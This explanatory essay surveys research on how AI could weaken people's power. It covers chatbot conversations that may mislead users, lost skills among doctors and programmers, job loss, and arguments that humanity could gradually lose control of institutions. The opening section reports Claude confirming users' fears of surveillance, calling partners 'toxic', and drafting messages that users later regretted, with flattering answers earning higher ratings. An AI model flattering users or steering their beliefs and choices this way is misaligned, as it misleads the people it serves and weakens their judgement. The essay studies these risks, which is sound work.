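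The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone really values, so they mainly counted conversations with the *potential* to disempower the user. In some, Claude told users that they were right to think the authorities were watching them. In others it called a partner "toxic", or drafted messages to a lover that the user apparently sent word for word. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had a severe potential to lead the user to false beliefs. Fewer had a severe potential to lead users to make value judgements or take actions that were not their own. With moderate cases included, the potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software.

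Evidence of actual harm was rarer still. The researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users sent a message Claude had drafted, regretted it and came back to complain that "it wasn't me". The real rates are probably higher, because many people who regret following advice never tell the adviser, and people with false beliefs do not know they have them. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would still mean 76,000 conversations.

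Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Those who showed regret about what they had done gave lower ratings, but those who had come to believe something false gave higher ones. A company that looks only at ratings would therefore miss some of its most serious failures. It might also train its models to repeat them, though the researchers found little sign of this when they used 360 invented prompts to test a *preference model*, a program that predicts which answers people will like and so helps to train a chatbot. The preference model did not strongly encourage or discourage disempowering answers.

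The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that potentially disempowering ones became more common. They could not establish why. People may have grown more willing to discuss their troubles with Claude. Or, as the models made fewer simple mistakes, people with ordinary complaints may have stopped leaving ratings, leaving potentially disempowering conversations as a larger share of the sample.

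All these figures are rough. A Claude model did the classifying, and its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a model that rated every moderate case as severe would meet it. The figures also lack a comparison with human advisers. Friends also call each other's partners toxic and help write each other's messages, and nobody knows how often people regret taking their advice.

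### Doctors and programmers out of practice

The most discussed evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) examined how doctors' unaided performance changed after four Polish centres introduced such software.

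*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors. In the three months before the AI software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies that they did without it. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The study was not randomised, so something other than the software may have caused the fall. For example, if doctors tended to use the software on patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. The review found no other direct evidence that AI had deskilled clinicians.

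A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI software. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp, or growth, at least 5 millimetres across. The less experienced doctors found such a polyp in 31.9% of colonoscopies before they had the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors performed about as well afterwards as at the start. The experienced doctors' rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, with no significant change.

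Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients while the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors who use the software for only some patients may look less carefully when examining the others, then recover once they stop using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest for this reason that deskilling may be temporary. But the experienced Norwegians did no better with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to get out of practice. The trial could also have missed a modest decline, as three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer after they stopped using the software.

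AI might even help beginners to learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with such software improved trainees' later colonoscopies. The study included only six doctors, so the evidence is encouraging but weak.

People who rely on AI while learning a skill may never acquire it. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) with 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers. All of them had to complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library, and a random half had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the half with the assistant scored 50% on average, against 67% for the others. They had finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who asked the assistant to explain ideas did much better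 in the quiz than those who had it write the code. However, the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn in the first place. The quiz also came straight after a single session, so the study doesn't show whether those who scored lower would have caught up with another week of work.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes similar results from other experiments, which have repeatedly found that AI help improves people's work at the time but leaves their unaided ability unchanged or lower. The effects vary widely with how the help works. Nobody can yet say whether this is happening across whole professions, the paper explains, because the experiments that measure learning involve only small groups. AI companies can observe millions of people at work, but their records show only what people produce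 with AI, not what they could do alone.

### From one conversation to a whole society

Small effects on individuals need not add up to a large effect on a country. Suppose a tenth of voters each have one conversation with a campaign's chatbot, which moves them 3 points on a 100-point scale, and a third of that shift lasts until polling day. The average shift across all voters is 0.1 × 3 × ⅓, or 0.1 points. The other side will have a chatbot too, which may cancel out even that shift.

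If most people use the same few assistants and those assistants lean the same way, their persuasive effects would add up instead of cancelling out. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could pass to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. They also describe a more hopeful possibility, in which cheap persuasion helps small charities and local campaigners compete with richer rivals, and voters learn more than they would from ordinary political advertising. None of the experiments tests either possibility.

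The effects of flattery are less likely to cancel out. If the lawyer and his wife each consult a chatbot that takes its user's side, both may become more convinced that the other should apologise. Something similar could happen between landlords and tenants, or between two political parties. This is speculation based on small effects in individuals, and the one study that lasted three weeks did not find that people became less humble about their own opinions.

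Loss of skill could also build up unnoticed if it affects a whole group at once. A hospital can cope with one doctor who misses too many growths, because her colleagues will notice. But if all its doctors start using the same software in the same month, their standards may slip together, and the hospital will have nobody to compare them with.

### Whether a lost skill matters if the tool works

Sharma and colleagues do not count sailors as disempowered if they can no longer steer by the stars because they have satellite navigation. The same could be true of doctors who rely on software to find adenomas. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients without the software and 35% with it, but in only 22% without it once they have come to rely on it. If the software is running for a proportion *p* of patients, the overall percentage is 35*p* + 22(1 − *p*), which is higher than 28 whenever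 *p* is more than about 46%. Patients as a whole would therefore gain from the software even if it were out of order a third of the time.

The calculation leaves out how bad the failures are. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots mishandled the aircraft and all 228 people on board died. French investigators pointed to the crew's lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. Automation has still helped make flying much safer overall, so it made sense for airlines to keep the autopilot and give pilots more practice without it. Hospitals could do the same by having doctors work without the software on some days.

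That remedy depends on being able to tell when the tool is wrong. A laboratory can confirm whether a growth was an adenoma, and a pilot soon finds out if the plane is losing height. No such check exists for a chatbot's advice on whether to leave a husband or how to vote, and people may have lost the judgement they need to assess it. None of these studies has measured whether years of relying on a chatbot weaken this kind of judgement. They measured skills that other people can mark right or wrong, such as finding growths and answering questions about code.

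## Job loss as a loss of income, influence and purpose

A translator who loses her living to AI may translate as well as ever, but employers no longer pay for her skill. Her job gave her an income. It also gave her bargaining power, because her employer needed the work and she could refuse to do it, and a role that other people, such as her publisher, depended on. A government could replace her income fairly easily, but her bargaining power and her role would be much harder to replace.

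### What a payment can replace

If AI makes a country richer, its government can tax the gains and pay everyone a *basic income*, a regular sum with no conditions attached. Workers whose employers still need them could then bargain harder, since they could afford to turn down a bad offer. A basic income would do much less for people nobody wants to hire. If the government cut their payments, they would have no work to withhold in protest, as nurses do when they strike.

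Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, when the state was short of money, Governor Bill Walker cut the payment by about half. Residents couldn't strike over the cut, but in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised to restore the full amount. Most dividends since have still been smaller than the old formula would have produced.

Votes can make up for some of the bargaining power people lose with their jobs. Pensioners, for example, have no employer to bargain with, yet governments are usually afraid to cut their pensions. Shares in AI companies would also give people more influence than cash would, because shareholders can vote on who runs a company. However, someone with a few shares would have very little say unless small shareholders voted together.

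### The wellbeing of people without work

Money can't fully make up for no longer being needed at work. *Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, describes an Austrian village where the textile factory had closed and most families had no work. The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. They borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging. Jahoda later argued that a job gives people a timetable, company outside the family, shared goals and status as well as pay. But the villagers were also desperately poor, which may explain much of their apathy.

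Later studies separated the effect of lost income from the other effects of losing work. In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?*, Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998) followed the same Germans for several years and found that unemployment reduced their satisfaction with life by much more than the lost income could explain. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, giving some paid work and others the same amount of money without work. Work improved wellbeing substantially more than cash did, and 66% of the workers were willing to keep working for a while without pay. The effect may be smaller outside a refugee camp, where people have more ways to fill their days.

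Some of the harm seems to come from failing to do what others expect. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in *Changing Identity* (2014) that unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they still had no job. In *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), Andrew Clark found that unemployment hurt British people less when more of those around them were also out of work. If AI did nearly all the work, nobody would need to feel ashamed of being unemployed. But young people would have no years of useful work to look back on, as a retired bus driver does. They would need other ways to be useful, and no study can yet show whether they would find them.

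### Disruption and full replacement

People who worry about AI and jobs may have either *disruption* or *full replacement* in mind. In a disruption, workers lose their jobs but eventually find others. In full replacement, hardly any human labour is worth hiring at a wage people can live on. Retraining can help workers in a disruption, but after full replacement there would be hardly any jobs to retrain for. Workers as a group also keep most of their bargaining power in a disruption, because employers still need human labour.

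Job disruption can do lasting damage. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes research by Pierfrancesco Mei, an economist at Goldman Sachs. Americans who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. "Exposed" means that AI could do many of the job's tasks, so the AI-exposed group includes people who lost their jobs for reasons other than AI.

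Mei found similar delays after earlier waves of technological change, in records going back to 1979. For years, the real earnings of workers displaced by technology grew more slowly than those of other people who had lost their jobs. Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over ten years as the rest. In the current wave, workers aged 35 and over who were displaced by technology have taken about five weeks longer to return to full-time work than other people who lost their jobs, while younger workers have taken three weeks longer.

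### The labour market in late 2026

Full replacement has not begun on any large scale. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000 jobs, but the loss was tiny for a country with more than 150 million. The unemployment rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work. It can also hide high unemployment in a small group, and most of the evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns young people.

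The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

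The shortfall came mainly from reduced hiring. Young workers in the most exposed jobs were not leaving or losing them at a higher rate than before. This would not show up in a count of layoffs, which excludes graduates who never get a first job.

Some of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' results suggest that AI caused the gap, though they do not claim to have proved it. The gap remained when they left out technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. Employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks outright, and was flat or rising where people use it more to assist them.

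Employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but the difference shrank to 9.1 points once the researchers adjusted for the share of workers in each occupation who had been to college. Demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be reducing that demand because it is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT existed, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's payroll records, which overrepresent large firms.

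French data show a similar decline in hiring. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the Banque de France, combined administrative records of hiring and departures with a survey of how firms use AI. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as translation and journalism, and 7.5% in the least exposed. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at about 75,000 permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations.

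But young people were also leaving permanent jobs less often, with departures down 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. When fewer people leave, employers have fewer vacancies to fill, so part of the fall in hiring may have nothing to do with AI replacing workers. Firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total number of employees. That could change. In early 2026, Genre and Parpais, also at the Banque de France, surveyed roughly 7,000 French firms, which expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

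The evidence that AI has reduced employment is even weaker in Canada. In a Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) compared occupations by their exposure to AI and how well AI could complement their workers. Employment generally grew from November 2022 to December 2025 regardless of exposure. They could not tell whether recent changes were due to AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, demographic shifts or trade tensions with the United States. A later Statistics Canada study, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found little evidence that AI had caused the decline in hiring of young people. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

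The Centre for the Study of Living Standards (CSLS, 2026) attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in Canadian youth unemployment to weak hiring. The problem is worst among 15- to 19-year-olds, whose unemployment rate had passed 20% by mid-2026. Few teenagers have office jobs that a chatbot could do, so a slow economy is a likelier explanation than AI for most of the rise. This is also a reason for some caution about the American and French results, because a hiring slowdown, whatever its cause, first hurts people without a job.

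Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). By comparison, a Labor Department survey found 7.4 million workers displaced for all reasons from 2023 through 2025. The Goldman count includes only announced layoffs for which the company named AI as the reason, so it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include layoffs that AI did not cause, since firms sometimes use AI as a cover for other motives, according to the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026).

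The monthly figures also vary widely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that employers cited AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. AI's abilities did not decline between those months, so the totals must depend heavily on a few large announcements and on what companies choose to say. In June, Goldman's economists used their own model to estimate that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. That estimate doesn't rely on companies' explanations, but it is only as good as the model's estimate of employment without AI.

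The evidence is consistent with some young people finding it harder to start a career, and AI is a plausible but unproven cause. It is a weak guide to whether full replacement will follow, because a job can survive until AI takes over its last essential task. A firm may keep a translator, and even give her more work, while software does 95% of the job, then let her go when the software can do the rest.

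### Why past automation created new work

Economists reasonably answer fears of permanent joblessness by pointing out that people have predicted it since the early nineteenth century, and new jobs appeared each time. *New Frontiers* (David Autor and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had a type of job that did not exist in 1940. Automation makes goods cheaper, so customers have money left for other things, and new technology creates tasks that nobody needed before. AI has already created some jobs. Goldman's economists estimate that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, although those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

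This reply depends on people being better or cheaper than machines at the new tasks. Tractors replaced farm workers but could not keep accounts, so a farm worker's child could become a bookkeeper. A sufficiently general AI system might learn the new job before the displaced worker did.

People could still find work even if machines were better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still hires him, because typing would take time away from her cases. Similarly, if computing power is scarce, its owners will use it where it earns most and leave other work to people. But the cost of having AI do a job limits what a person can earn by doing it. A translator can still make a living if AI does an hour of her work for £40, but if the cost falls to 20p, no employer who cares only about the result will pay her more than that.

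The economists' reply therefore fails if AI can do nearly every task, including the new ones, for less than it costs a person to live. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024), reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which wages can keep rising if automation is slow enough, but collapse once machines can do everything that people can.

Something similar happened to horses when engines began doing their work for less than the cost of feeding them. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Unlike horses, people own property, vote and like dealing with each other. Some customers will always want a human priest, nanny or singer, and the law may continue to require human judges. These jobs would give some people a role that others need, but there probably wouldn't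 be enough of them to employ everyone.

### Job displacement as an extreme risk

At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's old warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman may have had "the effect on jobs" in mind. Many people on Twitter found this funny. Two years later, the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone argued in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* that job loss and the threat to humanity's existence may be more closely related than they seem.

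Whittlestone builds on *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues. She begins with AI systems that can do most cognitive tasks more efficiently than people. Unlike earlier machines, these systems might reduce the total economic role of human labour rather than move people into other jobs. People would then have less influence over the economy, while AI systems would control a growing share of its resources and make more of its decisions. Eventually the economy might serve AI so well that it stopped maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains people need to survive.

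She accepts that these steps are debatable. One reader, replying under her post, denied that AI could take over most human thinking, because nobody can list all the kinds of thinking people might do. Programming was not a human skill five hundred years ago, and driving did not exist before the car. But new skills protect human work only if machines are slow to learn them, and AI systems now write much of the world's software and drive cars.

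The step from losing jobs to losing influence is more doubtful, because people who do no work can still own things. If everyone held shares in the AI companies and spent the dividends on bread, farmers and bakers, human or robotic, would still have a reason to produce it. If only a few thousand people held the shares, most people would be powerless, but the shareholders would hold the power, not AI. For humanity as a whole to lose control, AI systems would also have to gain control of property and government, which is why the longer argument relies on losses in the economy, the state and culture reinforcing one another.

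Whittlestone's advice is useful even to someone who doubts the last steps. She points out that asking how to give people without jobs the money to live, for instance through a basic income, is "very different from asking how to ensure people have power". She suggests asking whether people should keep certain jobs in politics, the economy and infrastructure so that humanity stays in control. Judges, tax officials and the engineers who run the power grid would then come first, whereas a campaign to protect jobs for their holders' sake might start with translators or call-centre staff.

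### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies would lose much of their reason to invest in people if AI systems produced most of the wealth. States build schools, hospitals and roads partly because healthy, educated people produce more and pay more tax. Income taxes and social security contributions supply about half of tax revenue in rich countries. Drago and Laine expect companies to replace junior staff first and then work upwards. The fall in hiring of young workers is consistent with this but could have other causes.

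Suppose an extra year of school costs a government £10,000 per pupil and raises the tax that each pupil will later pay by £25,000. The government gains £15,000 per pupil, so it has a financial incentive to fund the year even if it cares nothing for children. If AI cuts the extra tax to £2,500, the government loses £7,500 per pupil and will fund the year only for another reason, such as winning the parents' votes.

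Drago and Laine named their idea after the *resource curse*, the tendency of some countries with plenty of oil or minerals to have corrupt governments and poor citizens. A ruler funded by oil needs few taxpayers and can pay for a large police force. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic, so many oil dictatorships might have been dictatorships even without oil.

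Some countries have escaped the curse. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it has saved much of the revenue in a public fund. Botswana was one of the world's poorest countries when it became independent in 1966. It discovered diamonds soon afterwards, spent much of the income on schools and roads, and has held regular elections since. In 2024 the party that had governed since independence lost an election and gave up power.

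Good institutions can therefore stop a government from neglecting people whose taxes it hardly needs. However, Norway and Botswana still depend on human nurses, teachers and soldiers, so their experience doesn't show whether such institutions would last if nobody's work were worth paying for. Soldiers matter especially because many uprisings have succeeded when troops refused to fire on the crowd, and an AI-run army might not refuse.

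Qatar is another kind of counter-example. Its citizens have free schools and health care, paid for largely by gas, but an emir rules them and they have no political parties. Drago and Laine's argument is too strong if it predicts that rulers with an independent income always neglect their people. Such rulers may look after their people to keep the peace, or because they care about them. Qatari citizens are closer to the comfortable future than to destitution, with good services but little say over who provides them.

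Drago and Laine do not think the curse is inevitable. They want governments to strengthen democratic institutions before AI can replace most workers, and developers to build AI that makes ordinary people more productive instead of replacing them. Their advice to developers works only while a person with AI does better than AI alone. For some years after Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, a strong chess player with a computer could beat a computer alone, but today's chess programs gain little or nothing from human help.

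## The argument that slow harms can end in existential catastrophe

Drago and Laine expect governments to neglect people whose work no longer brings in much tax. Such neglect could be terrible but temporary. Two other papers argue that slow harms could lead to a permanent loss. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that many smaller harms could weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their society even as it keeps functioning and perhaps grows richer.

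### Many small harms and a trigger

In the conventional picture of an AI catastrophe, which Kasirzadeh calls *decisive*, one abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligence, kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. Ord had such an event in mind when he called an existential catastrophe "the decisive moment of human history". Under Kasirzadeh's *accumulative* hypothesis, many disruptions, each survivable on its own, build up and reinforce one another, though no single AI system threatens everyone. Society becomes less able to recover, until a shock it would once have absorbed destroys it. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

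Her main example takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have resisted the taxes that would have paid for an adequate basic income. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Faked videos and personalised propaganda are so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible. Both democracies and dictatorships use AI to watch their citizens, who have started to censor themselves. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led one. Criminals have learned to hack household gadgets, even mirrors and refrigerators, and use large numbers of them together to attack power grids.

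Then a cyberattack disables power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets, already unstable, crash. People riot, and years of disinformation have left them so divided and distrustful that governments struggle to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail as conditions change. Each country is too busy with its own crisis to help the others, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

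The earlier harms matter because they remove the usual means of recovery. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, but engineers restored most of it within about two days. The blackout in Kasirzadeh's scenario is far larger, and it happens when people no longer trust their governments and governments no longer cooperate.

The scenario is more convincing as a route to disaster than to permanent ruin. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. But those connections also helped the world recover from the pandemic. Scientists shared the virus's genome within weeks, several vaccines were ready within a year, and the world economy, which shrank by about 3% in 2020, grew by about 6% in 2021. Kasirzadeh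 doesn't explain what would stop the survivors of a collapse from rebuilding.

Her slow build-up also ends in a sudden collapse. A government that secured its power grid might prevent that collapse without reducing the propaganda, surveillance and unemployment. She could answer that a weakened society would fall to some other trigger, which is plausible but hard to test. She wants researchers to simulate how such harms interact, and acknowledges that nobody yet knows which warning signs would show that the danger point was near.

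### Losing control without a collapse

Kulveit and colleagues first posted their paper online in January 2025. Their argument requires no trigger, no sudden jump in what AI can do and no system that plots to seize power. It has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, fight, pay taxes and take part.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in most of these roles, including decision-making, art and companionship.
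3. Competition rewards organisations that replace people and punishes those that refuse.
4. Institutions that no longer need people drift away from people's interests.
5. Losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another.
6. The loss eventually becomes impossible to reverse in practice.

If all of this is true, people permanently lose most of their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies.

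Some later work conflates the two arguments. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines "gradual or accumulative loss of control" as disruptions that build up until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Its flowchart, however, follows the other argument, in which AI displaces human labour until people cannot afford what they need to survive, without any critical event. The difference matters in practice because better security for power grids would help against the collapse Kasirzadeh describes but would not help people whom no institution needs.

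### A government that lives on AI profits

In a hypothetical democracy of 20 million people, the government raises £100 billion a year. About £85 billion comes from taxes on people's wages and spending, £5 billion from AI companies and the rest from other sources. A company wants to build a data centre that would use most of the water in a farming valley of 200,000 people. The centre would bring in £300 million a year in tax. The valley's residents pay about £850 million, much of which the treasury would lose if they had to leave. Ministers turn the company down, and would do so even if they cared only about revenue.

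Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. The government now raises £140 billion, of which £110 billion comes from AI companies and only £15 billion from taxes on people. The valley pays £150 million in tax, while a new data centre there would pay £2 billion. If ministers refuse, the company can build across the border, where a rival government will spend the tax on better AI for its army. The ministers approve the plan. They can compensate residents generously, since half of the new tax would give everyone in the valley £5,000 a year.

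The residents can still vote, and an opposition party promises to close the data centres. But the government now uses the £110 billion it collects in tax from the AI companies to pay every citizen an income of £5,500. Most voters live elsewhere and don't want to lose the money. Many of them ask an AI assistant made by one of these companies about the dispute, and the party loses the election.

Nobody in this story has broken a law or seized power, but the government no longer needs its citizens' money, and they have come to depend on it. They have less influence than before but still have some, because they could close the data centres if they were willing to be poorer.

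### Whether institutions serve people because they need them

People gain influence from being needed only when they are free to withhold what others want from them. The Black Death killed a third or more of England's people in 1348 and 1349. Labour became scarce, and wages rose even though Parliament passed laws to hold them down. But when landlords in much of eastern Europe were short of labour in later centuries, they tied peasants to the land. Slave owners also needed the labour of people who were not free to withhold it.

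Kulveit and colleagues can accept this, since they claim only that being needed is part of what has protected people. It is harder to show that the other protections would fail without it. Rich countries look after pensioners and severely disabled people who will never work again. But the people who run those countries have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. Their sympathy might count for less once AI systems made most of the decisions.

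States with large oil revenues offer a partial test. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overstates the result when it says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which it describes as living on oil, are in "abject poverty". That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, which are closer to Qatar, where public services are good but citizens have little say in government.

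The paper proposes that governments pass a *token tax*, levied on the small units of text that AI models process, before losing their reason to care about citizens. The tax could keep people fed, but it would also make the state more dependent on AI, as in the imaginary country with the data centres, so it would protect people's influence only if they also controlled how the government spent the money.

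The essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions Kulveit and colleagues' starting assumption that institutions now serve people well enough for people to notice problems and correct them. If the public's grasp of the facts has already deteriorated, people may fail to recognise that institutions have stopped serving them. They would then have less influence left to lose, but it would be harder to defend.

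### Cheap substitutes and the pressure to use them

Unreliability is one reason AI has not replaced people in most roles. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, compares the best models to Ferraris, when most people are usually better off with a dependable Corolla. He thinks the gap between AI's capability and its reliability protects us, for now, from a sudden takeover. But he expects companies to close much of the gap by rebuilding human work to suit AI, and he worries more about this rebuilding than about a rebellion.

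His example of how reliability develops is Waymo, the driverless taxi company. It began in a marked-out part of suburban Phoenix with new roads and predictable sunshine. By June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. An office could create similarly easy conditions by redesigning its records and procedures for software. That would make it harder for people to take the work back, even if nobody had planned it.

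Influence might start to drift before AI can replace anyone outright. Sharma and colleagues point out that people working without AI will probably have to compete with people who use it before they compete with AI itself. If assistants pull their users' work away from human values but make those users much more productive, the altered work could crowd out the rest. For example, a publisher might find that reporters who let AI choose their stories produce four times as many. Sharma and colleagues' data offer only limited support for this, since they seldom found signs that Claude's users had acted against their values.

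Armies face stronger pressure than publishers do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will inevitably decide to replace human operators with AI systems, which are faster and may be cheaper. Operations could then become too complex for people to oversee. An army would also lose soldiers who might disobey. In September 1983, for example, a computer warned the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov of incoming American missiles, and he broke procedure by correctly reporting the warning as a false alarm.

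The same paper suggests that each country could resist the pressure by insisting that its rivals keep people in command of their weapons, because everyone is safer that way. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Governments have restrained commercial competition as well. Cotton mills saved money by employing small children, but in 1833 Parliament banned most textile mills from employing any child under nine.

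Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist replacing people to eventually lose out to those who don't. This claim is too strong as a general rule. It is most plausible for competition between countries, because no authority above them can enforce a ban on replacing people.

### Whether people would resist

Some critics reply to each loss that another part of society will make up for it. They argue that if people lose their wages, the state can tax AI companies, and if the companies capture the state, the public can protest. Kulveit complains in *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that these critics keep moving the hard part of the problem to whichever system is not under discussion. He has a point, but it does not follow that the economy, the state and culture will all fail together. The connections between them can also protect people, as when voters support taxing companies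 to fund independent journalism.

Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* that protection might not come in time because governments attend to visible emergencies. In Sahoo's scenario, governments rush to rescue any industry that serves people when it is about to fail, while ignoring the slow loss of people's economic role. Elections continue for decades, but the winners merely ratify recommendations that nobody understands. Sahoo does not measure anything, though governments' slowness over climate change makes the scenario easier to believe.

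Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. People interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička adds that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers.

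He expects conflict between groups that live off AI and groups that it has harmed. The upheaval might start before the technology arrives, because people will act on what they expect AI to do. He calls such an upheaval a *social singularity*.

Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that people would become powerless without resisting, but weaker reasons to think their resistance would succeed. The British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. The Hollywood writers did win limits on AI, but by withholding scripts that the studios still needed. His criticism is also slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for partial recoveries along the way. In her account, citizens resist surveillance, and governments respond by watching them more closely.

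Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of human control to be global and permanent, but their case for permanence is the weakest part of the argument. Jedlička expects AI to spread through Europe, China and the United States at different speeds and with different results, because their laws and institutions differ. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that heavy dependence on AI is not permanent while people have a realistic way out, and uneven spread could leave one. If one large region still had people who could run its hospitals and ministries, it could help others take back control, provided it had survived the competition.

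### Aristocrats and kings

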